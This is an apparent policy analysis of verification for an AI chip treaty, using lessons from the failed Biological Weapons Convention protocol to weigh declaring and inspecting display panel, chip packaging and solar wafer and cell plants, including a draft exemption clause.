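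Mahley first argued that no list of relevant US facilities would stay complete, because there were thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, and their number and locations changed often. The protocol would cover an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would then visit a random sample of those declared. He called this "twice-removed randomness" and said it would not deter anyone.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a state declares 100 facilities, hides a weapons project in one of them, and receives the maximum of seven random visits a year. That facility has a 7 percent chance of a visit each year, or about 30 percent over five years. The visitors would give two weeks' notice, and the host would decide which rooms and papers they saw. If one visit in twenty noticed something wrong, which is a generous guess, the chance of exposure over five years would be under 2 percent, or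 zero if the project were in an undeclared building.

Mahley was less convincing when he contrasted biology with chemistry. He said that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could visit every declared facility regularly, but the OPCW was already using a random draw to choose which other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) to inspect.

Mahley also objected that most visits would go to the countries least likely to cheat, since those countries had most of the biotechnology. He was right that visits would have favored them, but he overstated the imbalance, which the limits in Tóth's text reduced. If all 65 states needed to bring the protocol into force had declared something, the guaranteed minimum would have spread 26 visits a year evenly among them. The remaining 34 to 64 visits a year would still have gone mainly to countries with large drug industries.

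### Secrets and biodefence

Mahley said that even innocent details about a plant could be valuable trade secrets. A plant's total capacity reveals the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment may be what makes it efficient. A company that hid such details to protect them might look guilty, and a rival government could use that to support a false accusation.

The text left visitors few ways to take secrets away. Four people would come, and only the host could operate their instant cameras. Any other equipment needed the host's permission, and the host would get copies of everything collected. The Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, concluded that the confidentiality rules put "no undue burden" on the United States. That seems right for secrets a company can cover or lock away, but less clearly so for capacity, which an experienced visitor could estimate by walking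 past the fermenters.

The objections to weak detection and to lost secrets conflict, because any rule that gives the host more control protects its secrets better but makes the visit less informative. Mahley answered that the United States had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that they would still not provide useful or complete information. The American case rests mainly on this finding. A crew can kill a culture and sterilise its tank within a day, and the tank is then an ordinary fermenter again. If no incriminating evidence remains when inspectors arrive, giving them more access exposes more secrets without detecting more violations.

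The protocol's random visits were meant to encourage accurate declarations, make facilities more open, and help the organisation's staff understand the industry. Pearson and his co-authors did not claim that the visits would catch cheats, but they expected the protocol to build confidence "over time" and judged it better than the Convention alone. Pearson had run Britain's biological defence laboratory at Porton Down, so he knew the secrecy problem first-hand. The benefit he described is real but modest. A government with a secret programme would have to file false declarations every year and keep its staff quiet around foreign visitors. Governments probably differed over the protocol mainly because Washington judged visits by whether they would catch a violator, while supporters compared them with having no visits.

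The argument over biodefence was similar. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme, and Mahley said that the exemptions in the text would let a violator hide work in undeclared laboratories, while full declarations would expose American weaknesses. Tóth had tried to compromise by having states summarise their programmes, declare only a limited number of defence facilities, and give quantities of agents in ranges such as 10 to 50 grams. Both of Mahley's criticisms were fair, but they apply to any partial declaration, including those the United States makes under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

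The text did include a procedure for undeclared sites. The head of the organisation could ask a state to declare a facility it had left out, and any member could raise the matter. If letters and a meeting did not settle it and the state did not offer a visit within 21 days, the Council could impose one. The process would take well over a month, which was too slow to catch a violation at a biological plant because the state would have ample time to clean up.

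### Who disagreed

In February 2001 the European Union, speaking also for twelve associated countries, had asked Tóth for a complete text. In the two days before Mahley's speech, delegations speaking for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had backed the text as a basis for agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. That total must include the EU's members. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that some diplomats suspected other delegations had endorsed the text to "score cheap points" before an expected American refusal.

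Support had been weaker in the spring. China, Iran, Pakistan and Libya criticised the text when it appeared, and China objected to its declaration triggers, its clarification visits and how the Council would decide on investigations, as the Acronym Institute recorded at the time. China would have reason to repeat all three objections if a chip treaty covered its display and solar plants.

Two weeks before Mahley's speech, James Leonard, a retired ambassador who had helped negotiate the Convention, told Congress that finishing the protocol would serve American security despite its clear flaws (U.S. State Department, 2001). After the speech, New Zealand's disarmament minister called the U.S. decision troubling and a serious setback (Scoop, *US biological weapons stand a serious setback*, 2001). Mahley had rejected both the draft protocol and the negotiating approach, which Rissanen (2001) called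 a double rejection in *United States Rejects Protocol*. The group never resumed its work on the text.

### The talks in 2025 and 2026

The Convention's members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) notes that its work leaves the 1994 mandate untouched, so in principle states could still revive the old negotiation. For now, members exchange information through confidence-building returns, which are annual forms that no one inspects. The Convention has nearly 190 members, and Guthrie (2025) counted 117 returns by December 2025, a record for the sixth year running.

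Progress on the report was slow until 2026. By the end of the December 2025 session, the members had agreed on about half of it. By late August 2026 they had agreed on 93.5 percent, formally or informally (Guthrie, 2026, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*). The hardest remaining dispute was over export controls and sanctions. On verification, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any arrangement to treat all states equally.

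Twenty-five years after Tóth's text, the compromise on verification would create another working group to discuss the subject. Its experts would cover prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery, according to a United Nations transcript of the August session. Members had agreed on almost all of that wording, which includes no declarations, visits or investigations. The current working group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will consider its report in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

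### Which objections apply to chip-related plants

The objection about disappearing evidence mostly doesn't apply to lithography machines. A modern one weighs many tonnes and stands on a vibration-damped base, and specialists need weeks to install and align it. A company with 14 days' notice might be able to remove one, but it would leave behind the base, the gas and power connections, and a gap in the production line. The machine also has a serial number and a service history. In the earlier example, if visitors noticed something wrong in half of their visits instead of one in twenty, the chance of exposure over five years would rise from under 2 percent to about 16 percent.

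The objection still holds for wafers, dies and masks, which are easy to remove from a plant. A sensor plant can lawfully have an etching machine, and once the wafers are gone it may be hard to prove that the machine made holes for memory stacks. The same problem arises with packaging lines at display plants. Inspectors would then depend on records of material purchases and production, much as they would at a vaccine plant.

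Mahley's point about incomplete lists is much weaker for chips. A biology laboratory can open in a few rented rooms, but a display or solar factory is large, takes a year or more to build and is visible from the air. Small sensor, laser and university clean rooms are harder to list, so a size threshold like the protocol's 100 square metres would make sense for them, provided inspectors could ask about omissions.

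The complaint about visiting the wrong countries would be reversed under a chip treaty. A draw weighted by each country's number of declared sites would send many inspectors to China, one of the two countries whose behaviour matters most to the treaty. Beijing would probably call this discrimination, and most visits would still be to harmless plants.

Trade secrets would remain a serious objection even if companies could cover their process settings. A competitor could learn something about how a plant works from a full list of its tools, so inspectors should record only the machines listed in the treaty. Military work would cause more trouble, as it did in 2001, because some compound-semiconductor plants make chips for radar.

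Export controls would probably be the hardest of the protocol's problems to solve in a chip treaty. In 2001 one delegation demanded that members stop applying separate export control regimes to one another once the protocol took effect, and Mahley replied that the United States would not let its existing tools be weakened. China could make the same demand about chip-making machines in return for opening its factories, and the United States would have the same reason to refuse.

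## Display plants

The market research firm TrendForce sells a worldwide count of display plants, which no official body publishes. Its *TFT-LCD Panel Capacity Status* (2026) is a quarterly spreadsheet of LCD factories by maker and by glass size, with the amount of glass each maker processes. A treaty body could buy it and compare it with what states declare.

### How many plants there are

The only free count of China's LCD lines comes from the state news agency Xinhua. 人民網's *世界のディスプレイ、4枚に1枚は「中国製」* (2026) carried its report, which gives China nearly 20 LCD production lines and about 70 percent of world capacity. The count is probably low, because recent filings, broker research and trade reports name at least sixteen LCD lines in mainland China but omit most of the older lines of BOE, the biggest maker. Xinhua may have counted only lines for large glass.

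Panel makers number their glass sizes in generations. An 8.6-generation sheet measures roughly 2.3 by 2.6 metres, and a sixth-generation sheet about 1.5 by 1.85 metres. The table lists the lines named in its source reports, mainly OLED-Info's *China OLED industry* (2026) and *LCD行业月报* (胡, 叶 and colleagues, 2026), a broker's report on lines that expanded or closed between 2023 and 2025.

| Company | LCD lines in mainland China, by generation | OLED lines, by generation | Share of world large-LCD shipments by area, January–February 2026 |
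|---|---|---|---|
| BOE | 10.5, 8.6, 8.5, 6 | 8.6 | 29.8% |
| TCL CSOT | 11 (two lines), 8.6, 8.5, 6 | 8.6 (under construction) | 26.8% |
| HKC | 8.6 (four lines) | 5.5; a sixth-generation line is behind schedule | 12.7% |
| Sharp | 10.5 | none named | 6.0% (all its plants) |
| Tianma | 8.6 | none named | under 1% |
| Visionox | none named | 8.6 (under construction) | none |

The sixteenth line belongs to 彩虹股份 (Caihong), which had 4.7 percent of shipments. The OLED column is less complete because it omits the older lines that make phone screens. Counting those, the smaller Chinese LCD lines, and the remaining plants in Taiwan, Korea and Japan, the world probably has between fifty and a hundred display lines. This is a rough estimate, but the number is clearly small enough for a treaty to cover every plant without an output threshold.

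China's share of display manufacturing depends on the measure. According to figures from the consultancy Sigmaintell in HKC's January 2026 filing with the Shenzhen stock exchange, mainland makers' share of LCD capacity rose from 57 percent in 2020 to 74 percent in 2024, with 76 percent forecast for 2025. Their share of OLED capacity rose from 50 to 54 percent over the same four years, with 56 percent forecast for 2025. Chen Yanshun, who chairs BOE and is vice-chairman of the national industry association, told 卢 (2026) that the LCD share was nearly 70 percent. China accounted for 77 percent of the world's panel shipments by area in 2025, according to a government research institute's report covered in IT之家's *2025 年我国新型显示行业全球市场占有率超五成，显示面板出货面积超 2.2 亿平方米*.

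China's share is still rising, though more because older plants elsewhere are closing than because China is building. By HKC's count, only three LCD lines have opened anywhere since 2023, all of them Chinese. Investment in China's display sector fell 80.3 percent in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier (Kuo, 2026, *China optical display investment shrinks 80% in 1H26*). Under one Omdia scenario, reported by TechNode (2026), the LCD lines outside mainland China that serve carmakers could fall from seven in 2026 to three in 2028. OLED is the exception to the slowdown, with BOE, CSOT and Visionox all adding capacity (Cheng, 2026, *China expands OLED capacity, challenging South Korea*).

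These shares are mostly counted by the owner's country, whereas a treaty would assign declaration duties by the plant's location. Sharp is a Japanese company with a Taiwanese majority owner, but its 10.5-generation plant is in Guangzhou, so China would have to declare it. LG Display's former line in the same city has belonged to TCL CSOT since 2025.

Chinese display lines tend to be larger than those elsewhere, so China's share of plants must be lower than its share of glass area. Allocating inspections by number of sites rather than by glass area would therefore spread them more evenly across countries. It would also put more weight on small, old plants in Taiwan and Japan, which are the ones now changing owners.

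### Why a panel line cannot print an AI processor

Features made on a display panel line are about a hundred times wider than those on an AI chip, and packing density falls with the square of the width, so the same circuit would take about 10,000 times the area. At panel resolution, an H100's 814-square-millimetre die would need about 8 square metres, more than an entire 8.6-generation sheet.

The transistors would also be far too slow. Panel makers build them in thin films of amorphous silicon, polycrystalline silicon or metal oxide, which carry current much less easily than the single crystal of a wafer. Ordinary glass cannot withstand the hottest steps of chipmaking. The robots and process chambers take rectangular sheets and cannot hold a wafer.

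A violator could strip the building and install chipmaking tools, but would also have to modify the clean room. Japan Display's plant at Mobara, near Tokyo, made sixth-generation LCD and OLED panels until March 2026. According to TrendForce (2026), its clean rooms are unsuitable for making chips, though packaging firms or a data centre could use the site. By contrast, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, as cited by TrendForce, describes LCD plants as generally suitable for conversion to chip production. But the buyer it discusses, the memory maker Micron, wanted a site for packaging and assembly. Every completed conversion described below is for packaging, testing or computing.

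### What a declaration should contain

A display plant's entry would be much more useful if it included five items beyond what Part IX requires of chemical plants, and inspectors could check most of them in a day on site.

| Item | What the company reports | What an inspector can settle in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Glass | Sheet size, and last year's processed area in a range | The sheet size; the area only from records |
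| Lithography | Maker, model and finest printable line of every exposure machine | All of it, from nameplates and manuals |
| Silicon wafers | Any equipment that handles 200- or 300-millimetre wafers, and its purpose | Whether such equipment is present |
| Chip packaging | Panel size, finest wiring, largest package, type of chip | The machines and panel size; the chips only from records and samples |
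| Floor space | Clean-room area, and any part emptied, let, sold or refitted since the last report | Whether the floor plan matches the rooms |

The question about wafers needs an accompanying explanation because display makers can have lawful reasons to handle them. Tiny screens for headsets are usually built on silicon rather than glass, and China's industry ministry intends to support these microdisplays under the 2026–2030 plan. Inspectors would examine the lithography machines on a declared wafer line and treat an undeclared line as a serious finding.

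Most of this information is already public. BOE's 8.6-generation OLED plant in Chengdu began mass production on 17 June 2026. Xinhua's *China's next-generation production line to bring thinner, cheaper displays* (2026) gives its sheet size as 2.29 by 2.62 metres, its design capacity as 32,000 sheets a month and its site as 92.5 hectares. At full capacity, that is about 2.3 million square metres of glass a year. Companies also publish floor space when they want to sell a plant. DatacenterDynamics reported that Japan Display put the buildings at Mobara at 368,960 square metres, including 178,020 square metres of clean room.

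Two inspectors could walk all of Mobara's clean rooms in a morning and spend the afternoon on records. If aisles were 20 metres apart, the walk would be nearly nine kilometres and take two to three hours. A hidden wafer line of 500 square metres would take up about 0.3 percent of the clean-room space, so a floor plan with every partition marked would help the inspectors more than a long list of machines. By evening they could be reasonably sure that the plant had no lithography machine capable of printing AI processors, but they could not be sure what a packaging line had handled the month before.

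### Display makers that package chips

The best reason to include some display plants is that they are starting to do chip packaging, a step in making AI chips. Fan-out panel-level packaging replaces the round wafer that packagers have long used with a large rectangular panel. The packager places many dies on the panel and prints copper wiring that spreads their connections outwards. Rectangular panels waste less space at the edges than round wafers, and the wiring is a few micrometres wide, a width that suits the machines and staff of an old display line.

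Makers of AI chips are interested in display plants because chip packages keep getting bigger. They are also considering glass for the core of the board beneath the chips, since it stays flatter than the usual plastic. They would drill fine holes through the glass and fill them with metal to form through-glass vias.

Innolux, one of Taiwan's two large panel makers, has gone furthest into chip packaging. Its chairman said in March 2026 that its packaging lines were running at full capacity and making more than 40 million units a month, ten times the earlier level (聯合新聞網, *群創新事業報捷 FOPLP產量飆*). Packaging still brought in under 1 percent of revenue, and the best-known customer is SpaceX, for its satellites. The lines use a "chip-first" method, in which the packager embeds the dies before printing the wiring. A wiring fault therefore ruins a good die, a loss that a maker of cheap radio chips can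 accept more easily than a maker of AI processors.

In June 2026 TrendForce wrote that the display makers' mass-production packaging lines were used for power-management and radio chips (聯合新聞網's *集邦：TSMC加速布局CoPoS面板廠及相關材料、設備商藉FOPLP卡位先機*). No display maker appears to have been packaging AI chips in volume on its own line by late 2026.

In September, Innolux presented a "chip-last" packaging process, which adds the dies after the wiring is finished, for AI and other high-performance processors. The process uses panels of 620 by 670 millimetres with wiring as fine as 2 micrometres. 聯合新聞網's *群創布局 FOPLP 關鍵技術 搶攻 AI 商機* puts mass production in the second half of 2027, after customers have tested the process. Innolux would house the lines in its existing display buildings and test the bare dies and finished packages there.

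Innolux is also developing glass-core boards with TSMC for TSMC's next generation of packaging, as TSMC disclosed in June, according to TechNews' *面板廠變身封裝要角！群創打入台積電玻璃核心基板供應鏈，轉型 8 年終站上起跑點* (2026). TrendForce does not expect volume production of glass cores until after 2030. TSMC's own panel packaging, which uses smaller panels 310 millimetres square, should start trial production in 2027 and volume production in late 2028.

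AUO, Taiwan's other large panel maker, told 聯合新聞網 in June that it had the technology for panel packaging but would stay out of the business for now and put optical links for data centres first. According to TrendForce, it has nevertheless planned pilot lines for through-glass vias, fine wiring and glass cores in the second half of 2026. It is uncertain whether they are running yet. AUO's optical work could also bring it into AI hardware, because it wants to place micro-LED light sources beside the processor.

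In China, BOE is trying to industrialise glass packaging boards as one of its new businesses, according to Chen. The trade newspaper CENA counts BOE and TCL CSOT as early movers in glass-based packaging, with HKC behind them. None of the three has announced an AI customer, as far as the trade press shows. Korean display makers seem less involved. Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker, handles panel packaging there, rather than its display affiliate.

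As of late 2026, the reason to inspect these lines is the chip packaging they are about to start. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would already cover Innolux's 2027 line, because the draft's monitoring includes packaging and testing. The treaty should require a declaration when a company installs its first packaging machine, since customer trials come a year or more before mass production and might package enough chips for a small cluster. A panel of Innolux's size has room for 132 packages measuring 55 by 55 millimetres, about the size of an H100's package, so eight panels would be enough for a thousand AI chips.

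An output threshold would miss a line that size. A better trigger would combine fine wiring, say 5 micrometres or finer, with large packages, say more than 40 millimetres on a side. A line making tiny radio packages would then face only the ordinary display declaration, however many it made. A packaging line also cannot produce AI chips without logic dies and high-bandwidth memory from elsewhere, so a violator would mainly use it to finish dies that had escaped monitoring.

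### Display buildings with new owners

Old display plants are valuable to chip companies because they already have clean rooms, strong power connections and pure-water systems. Building a new packaging plant can take three to five years, according to DIGITIMES. Taiwan's panel makers are closing their smaller lines and either selling the buildings or converting them to packaging themselves (Kuo 2026, *Panel makers turn old fabs into AI-advanced packaging hubs*).

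| Former display plant | Buyer | New use |
|---|---|---|
| Innolux Fab 4, Tainan | TSMC | Advanced packaging |
| AUO 3.5-generation plant, Hsinchu | Powertech, a chip packager | Panel packaging, mainly to meet AI demand |
| AUO plant, Tainan | Micron | Testing memory wafers |
| AUO plant, Kaohsiung | ASE, a chip packager | Not announced |
| Sharp plant, Sakai, near Osaka | SoftBank, for part of the site | AI data centre |

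TSMC paid NT$17.14 billion (about $540 million) for Fab 4, primarily to expand the process it uses to mount logic dies and memory stacks side by side. TrendForce reports that the former screen factory is now TSMC's AP8 packaging plant, so a treaty would monitor it as part of the AI chip supply chain. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that when AUO agreed to sell its Tainan plant in 2024, it also sold a solar subsidiary's buildings in Taichung.

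The Sakai plant raises a different problem because it may become a data centre. Reuters' *SoftBank, OpenAI to build AI data centre in Japan, Nikkei reports* describes a planned capacity of 150 megawatts, enough to run roughly 100,000 H100s at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of servers and cooling. Under the MIRI draft, a cluster of more than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. If the display declaration lapsed when the plant stopped making screens, the building would drop out of the display register before anyone had entered it in the data-centre register.

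These changes can happen between two annual reports. Innolux planned to clear staff and equipment from its Plant 5 by June 2026 and Plant 2 by September. Kuo and Chen reported that for a time the market did not know who was buying Plant 5, and that rumours pointed to Micron and to a large packaging company. Plans can also change after they are announced. Japan Display first intended Mobara to become a data centre, but by September Micron and a maker of chip substrates were reportedly interested too.

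A treaty could require notice within 30 days when a display line closes permanently, and again when a buyer or tenant signs. As under the Additional Protocol, the site would stay on the list until an inspector confirmed that the clean room had been stripped. It could also come off the list once the new owner filed its own declaration. Plants that only assemble finished panels into modules could be exempt, but they would still need to report a sale or conversion, because Innolux is selling some of those plants too.

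### What display makers would object to

Display companies do not seem to have commented publicly on such a treaty, so their objections have to be inferred from what they normally protect. Their most valuable secrets are in new OLED methods, such as the ink-jet printing that TCL CSOT plans to use on the line it is building in Guangzhou. Managed access protects these secrets quite well, since inspectors can read nameplates from the aisle while the materials and the inside of process chambers stay covered. The inspectors' report needs to list only the lithography, wafer and packaging equipment.

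Output is sensitive for a different reason, which is that it shows how strong demand is. According to HKC's filing, panel makers have adjusted production to demand since mid-2022 instead of running at full capacity, which helped prices recover. Utilisation of the larger lines fell to 78 percent in 2022 and was back at 83 percent in 2024. Buyers could use current figures for each plant to see when a maker was short of orders. Declaring only annual figures in wide ranges would remove most of that risk, and TrendForce already sells estimates of each maker's utilisation.

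Companies would also worry about interruptions. The Chengdu plant is designed to start about 44 sheets an hour, so even a short stop would mean losing hundreds of square metres of screens. Inspectors can avoid stopping production by wearing clean-room suits, as visiting engineers do, and waiting for a routine service before looking inside a machine. To protect confidential property deals as well, the duty to report a sale should start at signature, not during negotiations.

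Chinese makers would probably also complain that the duty singles them out. Chen described displays to 卢 as a newly recognised national pillar industry, and Beijing is unlikely to treat access to it as a technical detail. Site-based counting and applying the same rules to Taiwanese, Korean and Japanese plants would help somewhat. Managed access cannot help if the treaty body then passes its reports to Washington unfiltered, as the MIRI draft requires. For ordinary panel lines, the treaty body should tell other governments only whether inspectors found the declaration correct.

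Managed access falls short on packaging lines because inspectors need to know which chips pass through the line and where they go next. A customer such as SpaceX would not want outsiders to see its chips, and an AI chip designer would object even more. Inspectors could accept a sealed sample and a count of packages instead of design files, and the packager could replace customers' names with codes that only the treaty body can read. Inspectors would still need to examine some chips and follow the shipments until the chips reached a declared cluster. A display maker that wants AI customers would have to accept the same monitoring on its packaging line as TSMC or ASE, but could keep the lighter duty for the rest of its factory.

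## Solar cell and wafer plants

Four kinds of plant make a solar panel. A polysilicon plant makes chunks of purified silicon. A wafer plant melts the chunks, pulls a large single crystal from the melt and slices it into thin square wafers. A cell plant turns each wafer into a cell, which produces current in sunlight. A module plant solders the cells together and seals them behind glass. The industry measures polysilicon output in tonnes, and wafer, cell and module output in gigawatts (GW), the peak power of the panels that a year's output would make.

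| Stage | World capacity, end of 2025 | Chinese capacity, end of 2025 | Chinese output, 2025 | Plants worldwide (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 3.7 million tonnes | over 3.5 million tonnes | 1.3 million tonnes | 40 to 75 |
| Wafers | 1,358 GW | over 1,500 GW | 680 GW | 70 to 135 |
| Cells | 1,584 GW | over 1,400 GW | 660 GW | 160 to 320 |
| Modules | 1,635 GW | about 1,100 GW | 620 GW | 330 to 820 |

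The world figures come from Jäger-Waldau (2026), *Snapshot of photovoltaics*, a yearly survey by a European Commission researcher. The Chinese figures come from the China Photovoltaic Industry Association (CPIA). CENA published CPIA's capacity figures, and *China 2025 Country Update*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA) research programme IEA PVPS, gives the output figures.

China cannot have more wafer capacity than the whole world, so at least one of these counts is wrong. ITRPV's *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics* (2026), which the German engineering association VDMA publishes, gives a still lower world figure of just over 1,230 GW. The sources probably differ on whether to count old lines, and Jäger-Waldau warns that a good part of world capacity can no longer compete. A treaty that used capacity to decide which solar plants must be declared would run into the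 same disagreement.

Nobody in this group counts plants, so the last column assumes an average annual output per plant of 50,000 to 100,000 tonnes for polysilicon, 10 to 20 GW for wafers, 5 to 10 GW for cells and 2 to 5 GW for modules. That gives a total of 600 to 1,350 plants, compared with perhaps 50 to 100 display lines. Some companies run several stages at one site, so the number of sites would be lower. The IEA presumably has a better list, because it has worked out how much the largest factory in each clean-energy industry can supply. According to the IEA's report, as quoted by pv magazine Australia (2026), one wafer plant in Inner Mongolia could meet the solar demand of the European Union and India combined.

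China made an estimated 80 percent of the world's solar modules in 2025 (IEA PVPS, 2026), and its share of the earlier production stages is larger. *光伏制造业 2026 年展望* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese credit outlook, cites CPIA figures that put China's share of world polysilicon and wafer capacity above 95 percent in 2024. The IEA's *Recent trends* projects that China will still supply over 70 percent of module demand and over 80 percent of wafers and polysilicon in 2030.

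### What the price war has closed

In 2024 the world could make more than twice as many solar panels as it installed, and panel prices had halved the year before. *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces much of the excess to Chinese local governments, which offered solar companies land, tax breaks and cheap finance after 2020. More than 40 smaller firms have since closed, left the business or sold themselves to a rival, according to Power Peak Digest's summary of the brief. In one of the larger deals, TCL Solar bought control of DAS Solar, which makes cells and panels.

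Attempts to close plants in an orderly way have gone badly. In December 2025 Chinese regulators introduced a fund to retire nearly a third of low-efficiency polysilicon capacity. In early January 2026 the market regulator halted what looks like the same scheme, a $7 billion industry plan, according to pv magazine's *China PV module prices expected to hit $0.12/W in H2* (2026). By August eight leading polysilicon makers had instead made a joint pledge on pricing (Willis, *Tongwei, GCL Tech, Daqo among eight polysilicon leaders to sign fair pricing*, 2026). Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) describes new Chinese standards on energy use and cost accounting, which followed in September, as a way to speed up consolidation.

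The closures have not reduced the number of solar plants worldwide by much, and the number may have grown. According to CPIA figures in TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets*, module capacity in 2025 fell 5.8 percent in China to 1,089 GW but rose 3 percent worldwide to 1,430 GW. Capacity outside China must therefore have grown by nearly half, from about 232 GW to 341 GW.

The price war has left much solar manufacturing capacity idle. Polysilicon makers were running at 32 percent of capacity in February 2026, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). The consultancy InfoLink put utilisation for 2025 at about 54 percent for wafers and 47 percent for modules. In the first half of 2026, Chinese cell output fell another 21.9 percent and module output 35.1 percent, as TaiyangNews reported from CPIA. The biggest listed companies together lost over 10 billion yuan in those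 six months (Touriño Jacobo, 2026: *Top Chinese PV players' combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026*), so more buildings will probably come up for sale.

### How far each step is from chipmaking

Polysilicon plants are chemical plants, and about 85 percent of production uses the Siemens process, in which a purified gas containing silicon breaks down on hot rods and deposits solid silicon. Chip companies buy silicon made by the same process but want it purer, typically eleven nines (99.999999999 percent), while solar companies have accepted anything from six nines to nine. This difference hardly matters for a treaty, because a violator would need little silicon and would buy it as polished wafers. The forty wafers that could yield a thousand H100s contain about five kilograms of silicon.

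Solar wafer plants are closer to the chip industry than solar cell plants are. Solar and chip-wafer makers both grow crystals by the Czochralski method, slowly drawing a seed crystal up out of the melt. Crystal size does not distinguish them either, because the largest common solar wafer is a 210-millimetre square, which measures 297 millimetres from corner to corner and so needs a crystal about as wide as a 300-millimetre chip wafer. In 2025 some solar companies started mass production with magnetic crystal pullers, which chip-wafer makers have used for years. A treaty that listed those pullers would cover more solar plants every year.

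Solar and chip wafer production diverge at the sawing step. Solar companies slice wafers with diamond wire, and the thickness of a finished wafer varies by about 11.5 micrometres, according to ITRPV. A chip wafer must be flat to well under one micrometre and have a mirror finish, or the lithography machine cannot focus on it. Solar companies don't need that finish, and cell plants start by roughening the surface with alkali so that it reflects less light.

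Cell plants share the most process steps with a logic fab. They dope the silicon with boron, coat it with aluminium oxide and deposit a layer of polysilicon about 110 nanometres thick. But their machines process wafers much faster. One boron furnace handles about 6,000 wafers an hour and a texturing bath handles 15,000, while a lithography machine in a logic fab handles a few hundred.

The screen-printed metal contacts are lines of silver paste, and ITRPV gives their width as about 20 micrometres in 2025, roughly 2,000 times the width of the finest lines on an AI chip. ITRPV forecasts 10 micrometres in ten years, which would still be too coarse for the wiring in an AI chip package. A few cell makers plate copper contacts instead, and some of those processes expose a light-sensitive film, but the lines are of similar width.

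Solar cell lines run in filtered air, but their rooms are typically at least a thousand times dustier than the space around a wafer in a logic fab. Converting a cell plant into a logic fab would therefore require building a new clean room inside it. Unlike a warehouse, though, the plant would already have pure water, toxic-gas handling, waste treatment and a large power supply.

Module assembly has almost nothing in common with chipmaking. The work is soldering, laminating and framing, in an ordinary factory hall.

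### An exemption in one sentence

Most solar plants are as poorly suited to making AI chips as hydrocarbon plants are to making weapons, so the Chemical Weapons Convention's exemption could have a solar counterpart. A first attempt might read:

> A plant site is exempt from declaration if in the previous calendar year it made only solar-grade polysilicon, solar wafers, solar cells or solar modules, and if it has no machine that processes round silicon wafers 200 millimetres or more across or that packages chips.

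The second condition relies on wafer shape, the simplest difference between the industries. Solar wafers are square, sometimes with clipped corners, and chip wafers are round. Chip-grade polishing, lithography and etching machines take round wafers, so an inspector could test the condition by looking at the wafer carriers on the plant floor. The minimum diameter spares solar laboratories, which often make experimental cells on small round wafers. "Exclusively" serves the same purpose as in the chemical treaty.

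**Firms that make both solar and chip wafers.** TCL Solar, formerly TCL Zhonghuan, has also made polished wafers for chip companies through a subsidiary. Because the clause applies to sites, its solar-only plants would stay exempt, but it would have to declare any plant with a polishing line. If a solar plant and a polishing line were side by side under one management, the whole site would become declarable, including square kilometres of solar production that inspectors don't need to see. The entry for a mixed site should describe only the buildings that contain round-wafer machines. A company might move its polishing line into a separate firm next door to keep its own site off the list, but that firm would have to declare the line, so the move would make little difference.

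It is less clear whether chip-wafer makers belong on this list. They supply every ordinary fab in the world, and a hidden line would need only dozens of their wafers. Their sales records might help an investigation, but a yearly visit to the polishing hall would not.

**Makers of chip-grade polysilicon.** Wacker in Germany and Hemlock in the United States sell polysilicon to both the solar and chip industries. Under the first draft, they would lose the exemption because some of their silicon is too pure, and inspectors would have to visit chemical works that cannot process a wafer. The boundary between solar and chip grades is also blurring. N-type wafers, which need cleaner silicon than the older p-type, had about 82 percent of the solar market in 2025 and should pass 98 percent within ten years, according to ITRPV's survey. The clause should say "polysilicon of any grade".

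The chemical treaty's wording does not address idle plants whose buildings change hands, and that gap could do real damage. A cell plant that made nothing last year did not make anything other than solar cells, so a government could argue that it still qualifies, even if the owner has gone bankrupt and a new tenant is installing machines. Such sales do happen, as when AUO sold a solar subsidiary's buildings in Taichung.

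Ending the exemption whenever a plant stops or changes owner would go too far. About half the industry's capacity is idle at any time, and mergers such as TCL's purchase of DAS Solar leave the machines where they were. It would be better to tie the exemption to what happens in the building. It would end if a wafer or cell building made nothing for a year, or as soon as somebody sold, let or cleared it for a different use. The duty to report should fall on the state, because a bankrupt company will not remember it. Polysilicon and module plants need no such rule, since a chipmaker would gain little from their buildings. The repaired sentence is longer:

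A plant site is exempt from declaration if it meets three conditions. In the previous calendar year, it must have made only polysilicon of any grade, solar wafers, solar cells or solar modules. It must have no machine that processes round silicon wafers 200 millimetres or more across or that packages chips. Each of its wafer and cell buildings must have been used for solar production within the past year and must not have been converted to another use.

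Thin-film solar plants, which coat glass instead of slicing silicon and have about 2 percent of the market, would fit under "solar modules".

### The case for listing them anyway

A violator could hide more in an exempt plant than in a listed one, because inspectors could enter it only through a challenge inspection and the government would judge for itself whether the exemption applied. There are hundreds of plants to choose from, some covering more ground than the largest logic fabs, so a line of 500 square metres would easily fit. A solar company is also a plausible buyer of deposition tools and process gases.

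Governments may not know about all of these plants. Grist's *China's solar industry is losing money. The country is doubling down anyway* repeats a South China Morning Post report that some manufacturers built illegal factories or made panels without permits. A duty to declare would give Beijing a reason to find them, but China's first list would be wrong, probably through no fault of the central government.

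Power supply is the strongest of these arguments, but it concerns hidden data centres, which are a different kind of violation. Polysilicon production is the stage that uses the most energy, even after Chinese producers cut their electricity use per tonne by 21 percent in five years, according to CENA. Daqo New Energy made about 124,000 tonnes in 2025. At roughly 50 kilowatt-hours a kilogram, its plants would have drawn some 700 megawatts on average, enough to run about 500,000 H100s. Most polysilicon capacity is idle, which leaves grid connections of that size unused, and a big substation there would not look unusual in satellite images. The MIRI draft's idea of inspecting aluminium smelters for hidden data centres would apply just as well to polysilicon plants. That is a reason to put them on the watch list for data centres, where inspectors would look for servers and cooling equipment.

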